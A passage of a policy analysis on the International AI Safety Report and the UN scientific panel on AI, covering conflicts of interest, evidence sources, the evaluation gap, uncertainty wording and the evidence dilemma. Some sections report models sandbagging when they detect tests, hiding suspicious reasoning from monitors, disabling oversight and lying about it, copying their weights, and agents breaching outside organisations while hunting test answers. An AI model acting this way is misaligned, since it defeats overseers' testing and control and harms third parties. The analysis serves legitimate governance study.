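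There was wider agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance, but efforts to do so only partly succeeded. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't bar those who have them. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties give a government that dislikes the panel's findings an easy reason to ignore them, even though the ties don't make the findings wrong.

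Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, lead the panel. It held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months later. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
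- the economy
- security, technical systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Several subjects that the Report dropped in 2026, including the environment, fit here. Ressa said at the launch that the members had been cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). The next annual report is due for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

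### Two assessments with one chair

A government might treat the same warning in both documents as a second opinion. That opinion is worth less if the two groups could make the same mistake for the same reason.

Suppose each of two assessments has a probability *p* of being wrong about some finding. If their errors are independent, the probability that both are wrong is *p*². If the errors have a correlation *ρ*, it rises to *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). To use invented numbers, if *p* is 20%, two independent assessments are both wrong 4% of the time. This rises to 12% at a correlation of 0.5 and 20% at a correlation of 1, where the second assessment adds no reassurance.

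The correlation is probably well above zero. Both groups summarise the same published research, and neither mandate gives them a right to see information that companies keep private. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. UN Panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are also senior advisers to the Report, and fellow member Balaraman Ravindran is India's nominee on the Report's July 2025 list. The UN Panel has also adopted some of the Report's framing. Its "evidence challenge", in which the proof that policymakers need may arrive too late to act on, is half of the Report's evidence dilemma.

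However, only four of the 40 members of the UN group also worked on the Report, and the rest include a philosopher, a specialist in children's rights and a physicist. Ressa has equal standing with Bengio. Her account of the consensus rule also suggests that the UN group is stricter about which claims it includes than the Report, which sets out contested claims and describes the dispute. A finding in the UN report has therefore survived objections from people who had no part in the Report. This adds some support for findings on well-studied questions, such as fraud or effects on jobs, but much less for findings on the capabilities of unreleased models, where both groups depend on the same few company documents.

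The shared chair adds a political risk to the statistical one. Bengio is one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he helps to run LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Hinton, rejects such warnings. A minister who sides with LeCun can discount both documents because Bengio chaired both. If someone else had chaired the second, the minister would at least have needed a separate reason to discount it.

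In 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended some overlap between the two efforts, through shared advisers, experts or staff, so that the UN could draw on the technical depth of a specialised report and that report could gain some of the UN's standing. They also warned that the specialised report could lose its independence under pressure to harmonise findings, and that the UN should not rely on it as its only source on advanced AI. A common chair is an easy way to get the benefits of overlap, but he is also the person best placed to harmonise the findings without anyone, including himself, noticing.

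### Rigour, speed and political support

Pouget and colleagues drew their proposals from a workshop in July 2024 and argued that no single body could produce an assessment that was rigorous, quick and politically accepted, because each aim makes the others harder to achieve. Traditional rigour means relying on peer-reviewed research, but much of the best AI work is never peer reviewed, and the newest data belong to companies. Wide support means bringing in many governments, each of which wants its own topics covered. Countries that fear missing out on AI want the assessment to cover its benefits, while others worry that this would dilute the discussion of risk. Involving officials in the drafting helps them accept the result, but it slows the work and lets political interests influence the text, especially on uncertain matters such as the likelihood of future scenarios.

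The Carnegie and Oxford plan called for two bodies. Scientists would have full editorial control of the annual report on advanced AI, while governments and scientists would write the UN's broader report together over several years, following the model of the IPCC. Its authors accepted that this second report would be slow and less independent because they saw value in the negotiation itself, since officials who had worked through the evidence would take what they learned back to their governments.

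The Report is more or less the first half of that plan, but it still lacks the permanent host they wanted. None of the three hosts they considered was strong on all four criteria: competence, independence, robustness against political disputes, and global inclusiveness. The network of AI safety institutes was weak on inclusiveness, the OECD had a strong record but a reputation as a club of rich countries, and the International Science Council had uncertain funding.

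The second half of what Pouget and colleagues proposed does not exist. The UN Panel covers the broad range of topics they had in mind, but governments neither write nor approve its report. Scientists control both that report and the International AI Safety Report, and governments have approved neither. The closest precedent for the Panel in their paper is the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, where governments supply data and comment on drafts but scientists decide. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economic benefits and safety standards. They also warned that a scientist-led process inside the UN could dilute the content on AI risks and still fail to gain the legitimacy that a universal organisation can give.

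Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed bringing independent experts, companies, civil society and governments into one body. Robert Trager was also a core contributor to the earlier paper, which notes that its authors did not all agree with every point. An annual report would be drafted by 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government. At least five of the UN Panel's current members would not qualify, namely the four from American technology firms and the Russian from the state-owned bank. Companies and civil society would have advisory councils, and each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, would then approve the report.

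The council's voting rule is meant to save time. The IPCC needs consensus, but Morse and colleagues would let two-thirds of the council (27 of 40 states) amend a sentence or approve the report, and any state that lost the vote could add a footnote of dissent. No single government could delete an awkward paragraph, as one could in Berlin, and the experts' wording would stand unless 27 states voted to change it. This is an improvement and makes a one-year cycle conceivable.

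But the rule would give a bloc control of the report. The developing countries' group has 134 of the UN's 193 members. If council seats followed the same proportions, the group would hold 28 of the 40 and could rewrite any sentence on which it voted together. Any 14 states could also block approval of the whole report. A government that hosts leading developers would have one vote, and if outvoted could only record its disagreement in a footnote. Morse and colleagues want a norm of always including the leading AI countries on the council, because leaving them out would undermine the panel's credibility. The United States of 2026 seems unlikely to accept a seat on those terms when it objects even to a panel of scientists with no power over it.

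The Report gave governments a right to comment, the UN Panel gave them almost no role, and the IPCC gives them final approval of every line. The United States has turned away from all three, so none of these designs would clearly have kept it involved. The case for government approval therefore rests on what it would do for other countries. Many developing countries asked for a formal link to the UN Panel and did not get one, and they are being asked to trust an assessment of a technology that is mostly built elsewhere.

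## Collecting the evidence

A government that relies on an assessment has to trust both the people who wrote it and the people who took the measurements it uses. For frontier AI, the company that built the model often takes those measurements.

### Sources of the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. Much of it comes from these places:

- Research papers from universities, non-profits and company laboratories, many of them preprints that no journal has reviewed.
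- Developers' own documents. A system card accompanies a new model and gives the results of the developer's tests. Companies also publish safety frameworks and reports on people who misuse their services.
- Government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested how well two models could perform the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers. They did well at obtaining computing power and less evenly at the rest.
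- Incident records, such as the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, which depend heavily on news coverage.

The evidence is strongest on harms that have already happened, such as fake media. For risks from future models, the report had to rely on laboratory experiments, modelling and theory.

An asterisk in the reference list marks a source as "industry-affiliated", meaning that a for-profit AI company published it or more than half of its authors work for one. Readers can therefore trace a finding and see whether its source is industry-affiliated. But a university paper gets no asterisk even if a company funded it or supplied the model.

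### Tracing the cyberattack finding

The 2026 edition finds "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. For state-linked groups, it cites four documents, two by OpenAI and one each by Google and Anthropic. In each, the company reviewed how its own service was used and described the users it believed were attackers. Only the company holds those records, so outsiders can't check its attributions or count the attackers it missed. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines won't appear in any company's records.

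The other claims about real attacks have similar origins. The claim that AI tools and AI-generated ransomware are on sale in underground markets comes from Anthropic and Google. The best-known case, an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work, comes from a single Anthropic report about the misuse of its own model. In the edition's table of threat trends, eleven of the fourteen sources have an asterisk. Some of those eleven come from firms that sell protection against cyberattacks, such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which have a commercial reason to describe the threat as growing.

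The evidence on what AI systems can do is more independent. Only one of the four cyber benchmarks that the edition plots over time has an asterisk. Google says its Big Sleep agent helped find a serious flaw in a widely used database engine. Outsiders can confirm that the flaw was real from its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, but the account of the agent's role comes from Google.

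The most quoted number in the section is 77%, the share of software flaws that AI found in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The measurement is unusually solid because DARPA had planted the flaws and knew the right answers. But the 2026 edition attributes the 77% to a single AI system, whereas DARPA's announcement gave it as the combined share for all the finalist teams' systems. The section's summary also places this system in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. This ranking can't come from the DARPA final, where every team entered an AI system, so it probably comes from another contest. The mistake is small, but a minister's adviser who relied on the summary would overestimate what one system could do in 2025.

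Bengio and colleagues also note that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. The lack of reports is limited evidence that none had occurred, because attackers keep quiet, victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program broke in, and an AI developer sees only what passes through its own service.

Outsiders can check even less of the evidence on biological weapons. The edition's graph comparing AI systems with experts on weapons-related tasks uses figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The one study that found AI substantially helped people with harmless stand-ins for weapons work appeared in an Anthropic system card, while earlier studies had found small effects or none. Independent researchers did find that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. But weapons treaties and security laws limit what anyone may test or publish, and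 much of the relevant data is classified.

The cyber finding is still credible, because three competing companies saw the same pattern and a company gains little by announcing that foreign spies use its product. But a regulator can't tell from these reports how often attackers use AI. The number of known cases could rise because attackers use AI more, or because companies have become better at noticing.

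### The evaluation gap

A regulator could rely less on developers' accounts of misuse if tests showed in advance what a model would do. But according to Bengio and colleagues, pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. They call this problem the "evaluation gap" and give three reasons for it.

First, many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to measure. A multiple-choice test, for example, may let a model find the right answer by a shortcut. Second, a model that does well on a benchmark may still do badly with real users. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores barely changed. Third, testers can't think of every way a model might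 fail. People have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Cyber tests can overstate or understate the danger, so a regulator can't correct for the error by adjusting every result by the same amount. A model will look more capable than it is if it saw the test questions in training, and less capable if it is tested without the right supporting software. Outside groups have reportedly got better hacking results from some models than pre-release tests had shown.

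Test results are less reliable when the model can tell that it is being tested, which the 2026 edition found to be increasingly common. In tests of o3, researchers read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before answering, and found passages in which it considered whether the task was a test. In one of these tests, the model was told that a high score on questions about dangerous capabilities might lead its developers to remove those capabilities. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would restrict their release, which testers call sandbagging.

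A little arithmetic shows what it does to a test result. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has some dangerous tendency. The test detects the tendency with probability *d* if the model doesn't recognise the test, and never if it does. The model recognises the test with probability *r*, and the test gives no false alarms. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous anyway is

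*p*(1 − *d*(1 − *r*)) / (1 − *pd*(1 − *r*)).

Suppose *p* is 10% and *d* is 90%. If the model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the regulator's estimate from 10% to about 1%. If it recognises the test half the time, the estimate falls only to about 6%, and if it does so nine times out of ten, to about 9%. In the last case the regulator has learned almost nothing, although the test report looks the same in all three. The regulator therefore also needs to know *r*, the rate at which the model recognises the test. Developers are best placed to estimate it because they can read the full chain of thought, which outsiders can't do for most closed models.

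Researchers have tried to train this behaviour away, with partial success. Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can also teach it to produce reasoning that looks innocent, so the monitor reports fewer problems even though the problems remain.

There was no sign by December 2026 that this had improved. OpenAI reported that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to *AI safety*, a page on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI that credits the story to The Decoder. The UK AI Security Institute separately warned policymakers that the monitoring of AI models was advancing too slowly compared with the models. A day before the OpenAI story, the page had carried one about OpenAI models solving what was described as the hardest British cybersecurity test. That result calls for caution, since a model that adapts to tests could be more capable than its score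 suggests.

### What climate scientists measure from outside

In March 1958 Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The concentration was then about 315 parts per million, and it has since passed 420. NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, has taken its own measurements on the same mountain since 1974, so two groups check each other's results. Many countries share the work of recording temperature with weather stations, satellites and almost 4,000 drifting ocean floats. Coal companies don't own the instruments that make these measurements, though they can dispute what the readings mean.

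Climate science also uses figures from emitters. Governments estimate their own national emissions, largely from fuel statistics, and report the totals. But scientists can check these figures against measurements of the atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries were reporting no production of CFC-11, a gas used in making foam, by 2010. In 2018, scientists showed from air samples that emissions had been rising again since about 2012. A year later, another team used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement and the emissions fell.

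Such networks are also politically vulnerable, because governments pay for them and some of those governments are large emitters. In 2025 the White House proposed a budget that would have ended funding for NOAA's work at Mauna Loa, but no single government could stop all the measurements.

Some facts about AI could be collected in the same way, while others can't leave the company unless it lets them out.

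| What a government would like to know | Can outsiders measure it? | How, or what prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of released models | Yes | Anyone can buy access and run tests; open-weight models run on the tester's own machines |
| Number, size and power use of large data centres | Largely | Satellite images, building permits and grid connections |
| How many people and firms use AI | Largely | Surveys |
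| Damage to victims | Partly | Police, hospitals and hacked organisations keep records, but the link to AI is often uncertain |
| What a data centre is computing | No | Only the operator and its customers know |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | No | Only the developer can run them |
| Misuse of closed models | No | The company holds the records |
| What agents do inside a company | No | The company holds the records |

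Outsiders can measure only the items that describe AI already on the market or the machines used to make it. Most of the items they can't measure concern what happens before release, when a regulator still has time to act.

Released models may also respond differently to an outside network's tests than to ordinary use, a problem Keeling didn't have when measuring carbon dioxide. Testers could reduce this problem by using ordinary customer accounts and giving the model tasks that look like ordinary work. Making the tests realistic would be expensive, and they would show little about dangerous skills that the developer's filters block for ordinary customers.

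### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several outside organisations, and the public learned of some cases much faster than others.

The Hugging Face case became public fastest. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hindustan Times reported that the agents were looking for the answers to the test they were taking.

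Anthropic's cases took longer to become public. Anadolu Agency reported that the company disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government agency in June, and the public heard about it in September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it during the UN General Assembly. It was the first known case of its kind against a government agency.

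The February edition had described most of the factors involved. It explained reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well without doing the task. The Hugging Face agents' search for test answers fits that description closely. Bengio and colleagues also listed three conditions for a loss of control: a system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and its environment gives it the opportunity. In September Bengio, speaking for the UN Panel, said that all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

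But a reader of the February edition would not have expected this within months. According to that edition, AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks because they lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. It also said that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. The second statement is still defensible, because Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and people did eventually stop the Hugging Face attack. The UN Panel defines loss of control more broadly, as any situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel also points out that stopping this attack doesn't guarantee that people can stop the next one.

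The way the edition divides its subject may also have hidden the connection. It puts cyberattacks under malicious use, where a person wants to do harm and AI helps, and treats reward hacking mainly as something that spoils test results. In the summer's cases, nobody had ordered the attacks on outside organisations. They began in a developer's own test, although testing was supposed to be how developers and governments found out about danger.

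No literature review could have found these cases earlier, because nobody had published an account of them and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released. A review could have combined existing findings to warn that agents under test might attack outsiders, and a regulator could then have asked developers how they isolate their tests. But the regulator would have needed the victims' records or a report from the developer to learn that such an attack had happened.

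### Other ways to collect evidence

#### Reports from states

Other fields require such reports. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO can also ask a state to confirm unofficial information. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a notice about cases of pneumonia on the Wuhan health commission's website, and the WHO then asked the Chinese authorities for details. The system's weakness is that a country can suffer for reporting honestly. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned travellers from southern Africa within days.

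Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which deal with this problem, the sole purpose of a crash investigation is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. The state where the aircraft crashes investigates, and the states that built and operated it can send representatives. An equivalent rule for AI would have let Australian investigators examine OpenAI's records of the June breach, with American officials taking part, and publish what they found.

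The International Atomic Energy Agency goes further and checks what states declare. Its inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. This works because uranium is a physical material that is hard to produce. Inspectors could count AI chips similarly, but a model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. Even in the nuclear field, governments have needed outside measurements. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident.

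The United States and China have taken a small step towards reporting between states. According to the Center for AI Safety, both countries announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents after their leaders met in September. The channel may help the two governments in a crisis, but it won't help Kenya, Brazil or the writers of the next edition unless somebody publishes the information shared through it.

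#### Duties on developers

Laws can also require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Much of the definition of an incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not count. The state keeps the individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Anyone reviewing the literature could therefore learn from SB 53 roughly how many incidents occurred, but not what went wrong in them.

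Trying to analyse a developer from the outside helps show what a disclosure law should ask for. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used AI companies' public safety frameworks and related documents to model a generic developer that uses AI agents for its own coding. They then applied three methods from safety engineering, including STPA, and noted every point where the public documents lacked the information they needed. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe access controls and monitoring in some detail, but they often don't identify who is in charge. For example, they don't name anyone with the authority to pause an agent's work or the responsibility for reporting incidents. One role can expand the use of a model before an audit is complete, but no corresponding role can restrict it.

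Carlucci and colleagues add that a company may have such people and not say so. They propose turning each gap into a specific request for disclosure. This is more useful to a regulator than a general duty to be transparent, because a company can satisfy a general duty with a long document that leaves out the important part. Specific requests can also cover timing. For example, they point to a 30-minute delay in monitoring, which matters if an agent can do serious damage in five minutes. Still, a disclosure is the company's own account, so somebody has to check it.

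#### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators who work with the model before release can do some of that checking. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess their capabilities. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this with an earlier government directive that asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their cyber capabilities.

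GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July. Two days later the attack on Hugging Face began, and a GPT-5.6 model was among the attackers. The government's assessment may still have been sound, because it covered only the models' capabilities. The attack arose from what the models did without being told to, in a test where OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the usual safeguards. To catch this kind of problem, evaluators need access to unreleased models, the full chain of thought, and the company's records of how its agents behave at work.

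Companies could also test each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to do this earlier in 2026, according to a report in The Information summarised by the Center for AI Safety. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find faults, but a company may hesitate to embarrass a rival that will test its models next.

State evaluators are probably the better choice for the most sensitive tests, since they can handle classified material and have no product to sell. But their findings go first to their own government. An official in London or Washington may read a full account of an unreleased model, while an official in Nairobi sees only what the institute or the developer decides to publish. The Report, too, can draw only on this published material.

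## Stating agreement, disagreement and uncertainty

A minister reading an assessment of AI has to judge from its wording how sure the writers are, because she doesn't see the test logs and incident records behind it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned their government of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of those responsible for the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, and was startled to learn that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much less. When he then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they'd had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

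### What a government can do with a finding

Suppose a measure costs *C*, the harm it guards against would cost *H*, and the measure removes a share *e* of the risk. A government that compares only expected costs should adopt the measure if the probability of the harm is above *C*/(*eH*). In an invented example where the measure costs 2, the harm would cost 100 and the measure halves the risk, the threshold is 4%.

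If every credible estimate is above 10%, the finding is certain enough for this purpose. Experts may still disagree about whether the true figure is closer to 10% or 30%, but the government doesn't need to wait for them to agree.

If the estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, the dispute matters, because some experts are in effect telling the government to act and others are telling it not to. The government can look for a cheaper measure that would be justified at a lower probability, prepare the expensive one and decide in advance what would trigger it, or fund research on the point that divides the experts. If nobody has any basis for an estimate, the government should spend mostly on research and avoid steps it couldn't reverse.

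An official therefore needs to know which of these situations she is in. Vague wording hides this. It also damages the shared picture, because one government can read "modest likelihood" as 10% and another as 0.1%, and both believe they agree. Uncertainty about where a danger begins can weaken cooperation further.

### The IPCC's two scales

IPCC authors have a common vocabulary for this, in its present form since 2010. They first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. From the two ratings they derive a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If confidence is high enough and the finding concerns something with a probability, they can add a likelihood term:

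| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence and likelihood are easy to mix up. Anyone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Low confidence in a finding means that the science can't yet support much of a claim either way, not that the event is improbable.

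The scale lets a government follow a claim from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 it judged it "very likely" that humans had caused most of the warming, and in 2013 "extremely likely". The claims weren't exactly the same, but an official who compared the reports could see that the chance of error had fallen from as much as a third to at most a twentieth.

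Readers don't always understand the IPCC's likelihood terms as intended. When David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the 2007 IPCC report, many took "very likely" to mean well under 90%, though the report defines it as more than 90%. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the number was printed next to the word. An AI assessment that borrowed the scale should print the numbers too.

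### Gaps, disagreements, scenarios and forecasts

The International AI Safety Report has no such scale. It uses ordinary phrases such as "some experts" and "strong evidence" to describe how much is known.

The International AI Safety Report also describes uncertainty by listing gaps in the evidence. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers lack threat models, or detailed accounts of how the harm would happen. Researchers also cannot say how dangerous a model must be before mandatory safeguards are warranted. Research funders can use such a list almost as it is, but it would be more useful to regulators if it ranked the gaps by how much an answer would change a decision.

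The report's descriptions of disagreement are most useful where they explain what the experts disagree about. Economists are divided on whether AI will cause lasting unemployment, and the International AI Safety Report traces much of the division to whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether enough new kinds of work will appear. A labour ministry can watch for both developments, but it can't act on a bare statement that economists disagree.

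The 2026 edition added scenarios and forecasts. Four OECD scenarios describe what AI systems might be like in 2030. In the first, they still make things up and need close human support. In the second, they are useful assistants. In the third, they are expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, and in the fourth, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. Each scenario comes with a historical parallel. Stalled progress would resemble the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, while accelerating progress would resemble DNA sequencing after 2000.

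All four scenarios are "plausible", and none has a probability. A government can still test a draft law against each, for example by asking whether a licensing scheme designed for assistants would cope with systems that do a month's work unsupervised. But it may be tempted to pick a scenario in the middle, or to treat each as having a one-in-four chance. Climate researchers' highest-emissions scenario also had no probability attached, and many users took it for the expected future.

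Forecasters have to give a specific number. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, they estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record at prediction, gave 8%.

One common way to score such answers is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the speed-up happens, the specialists will score 0.64 and the superforecasters 0.85. If it doesn't, the specialists will score 0.04 and the superforecasters less than 0.01. A single result is weak evidence, but over many questions a government would learn whose forecasts to trust.

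One forecast in the 2026 edition can already be checked. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gave even odds that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It should have little trouble with the undergraduate-level problems, so AI has very probably passed 75% more than three years early.

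The forecasters have some excuse, because they were predicting scores on a faulty test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Results should also exceed a median forecast half the time, but not often by this much, and the institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. A ministry that had planned around these numbers would now have an outdated value in its process model, but it could at least see that the value needed updating.

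### Loss of control through the editions

The statement on loss of control is much harder to check. It has appeared in every full edition, each time in slightly different words.

| Edition | What counts as loss of control | Current systems | Expert views on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" AI systems, even if they are clearly causing harm | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | Implausible; likely; or "low-likelihood" but severe |
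| January 2025 | Systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | Implausible; likely; or "modest-likelihood" but severe |
| February 2026 | Regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" | They lack the capabilities, "but they are improving in relevant areas" | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention given the severity |

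In 2024 the case for concern rested largely on theory, and the experimental support was weak. Bengio described mathematical models in which idealised agents resist interference because being switched off would stop them from reaching their goals. He cautioned that most of this work assumed randomly chosen goals, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals of real systems.

By January 2025, outside testers commissioned by OpenAI before the release of its o1 model had found that the model had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning that it could pursue a goal by evading human oversight. Bengio and colleagues called the advance modest. They also made a claim that planners could use: AI was unlikely to gain the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out.

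The First Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, reported a few studies in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and misled the evaluators about their capabilities or training objectives. The evidence came mainly from laboratory settings, and the update stressed that the implications for ordinary use were very uncertain.

The 2026 edition added more experiments. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also treated the deployment environment as a separate factor alongside capabilities and propensities,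 so a regulator could now ask what a system has access to and what it is allowed to do.

The evidence clearly grew, but the wording is a poor guide to how much the writers' assessment changed. "Low-likelihood" became "modest-likelihood" in 2025, and neither term had a number, so a reader can't tell whether the experts thought the risk had risen or someone just preferred a different word. The 2026 summary no longer mentions the group that considered loss of control "likely". These experts may have changed their minds, or the writers may only have merged two groups.

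The definition also became stricter between 2024 and 2026, so an incident could meet the earlier wording but not the later one. Under the earlier wording, the claim that current systems lack the capabilities would be harder to defend after the agent attacks of summer 2026.

On the IPCC's scale, the finding about future systems would probably rate as limited evidence and low agreement, which means low confidence and normally no likelihood term. That rating would be honest, but a hurried minister might read "low confidence" as "unlikely". The IPCC faced the same problem with ice-sheet collapse. Its 2021 report stated that sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and labelled this low confidence. A coastal planner can use that statement because it describes both the bad case and how little is known about it.

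### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about such risks before the evidence is settled. They may act too early on weak evidence or wait too long for proof. This evidence dilemma arises because AI capabilities can jump within months, while researchers need time to gain access to systems, study their effects and agree on their findings. Bengio and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, a sudden leap in capability could make mitigation impossible for a government that waited.

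The problem is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can't foresee a technology's harms while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time they see the harms, changing it has become expensive and slow.

The 2025 edition describes two arrangements that may ease the dilemma. In the first, a company or government agrees in advance on a safeguard that takes effect when specified evidence appears. This avoids adopting the safeguard too early, but it works only if tests detect that evidence. In the second, the burden of proof shifts to developers, who have to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Somebody then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

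Regulating too early and regulating too late are rarely equally bad in practice. A parliament can repeal a reporting duty that proves useless, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The argument for waiting is therefore weaker when the step being regulated is harder to reverse.

#### Demands for evidence as a cause of delay

The Report describes the dilemma as though evidence accumulates regardless of policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that policy partly determines how much evidence there is. If a government refuses to require disclosure until it has proof of harm, the companies that hold the proof have no duty to disclose it, and the lack of evidence becomes a reason to keep doing nothing.

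They also argue that the existing evidence is biased towards some risks and against others. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, fixed the problems after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can easily measure, so a model's open slurs get more attention than its subtler associations. And a clean record is weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. If each flight had the same independent chance of failure, that chance could have been as high as 28% and still be compatible with nine successes at the usual 95% level.

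Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with those that industry and its allies once made about tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. They print three unattributed quotations and ask the reader to guess which is about AI, which is hard to do. The comparison is a good reason to ask who is calling for more evidence. It doesn't show that the AI risks are real, since a sincere sceptic and a lobbyist can use the same words. There was also a great deal of evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer, whereas there is little evidence for some AI risks.

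Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. They call its proposed milestones too vague to act on and complain that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. Casper and Bommasani have both belonged to the Report's writing group since the interim edition, which may help explain why its discussion of the evidence dilemma gives equal space to the fears of acting too early and too late.

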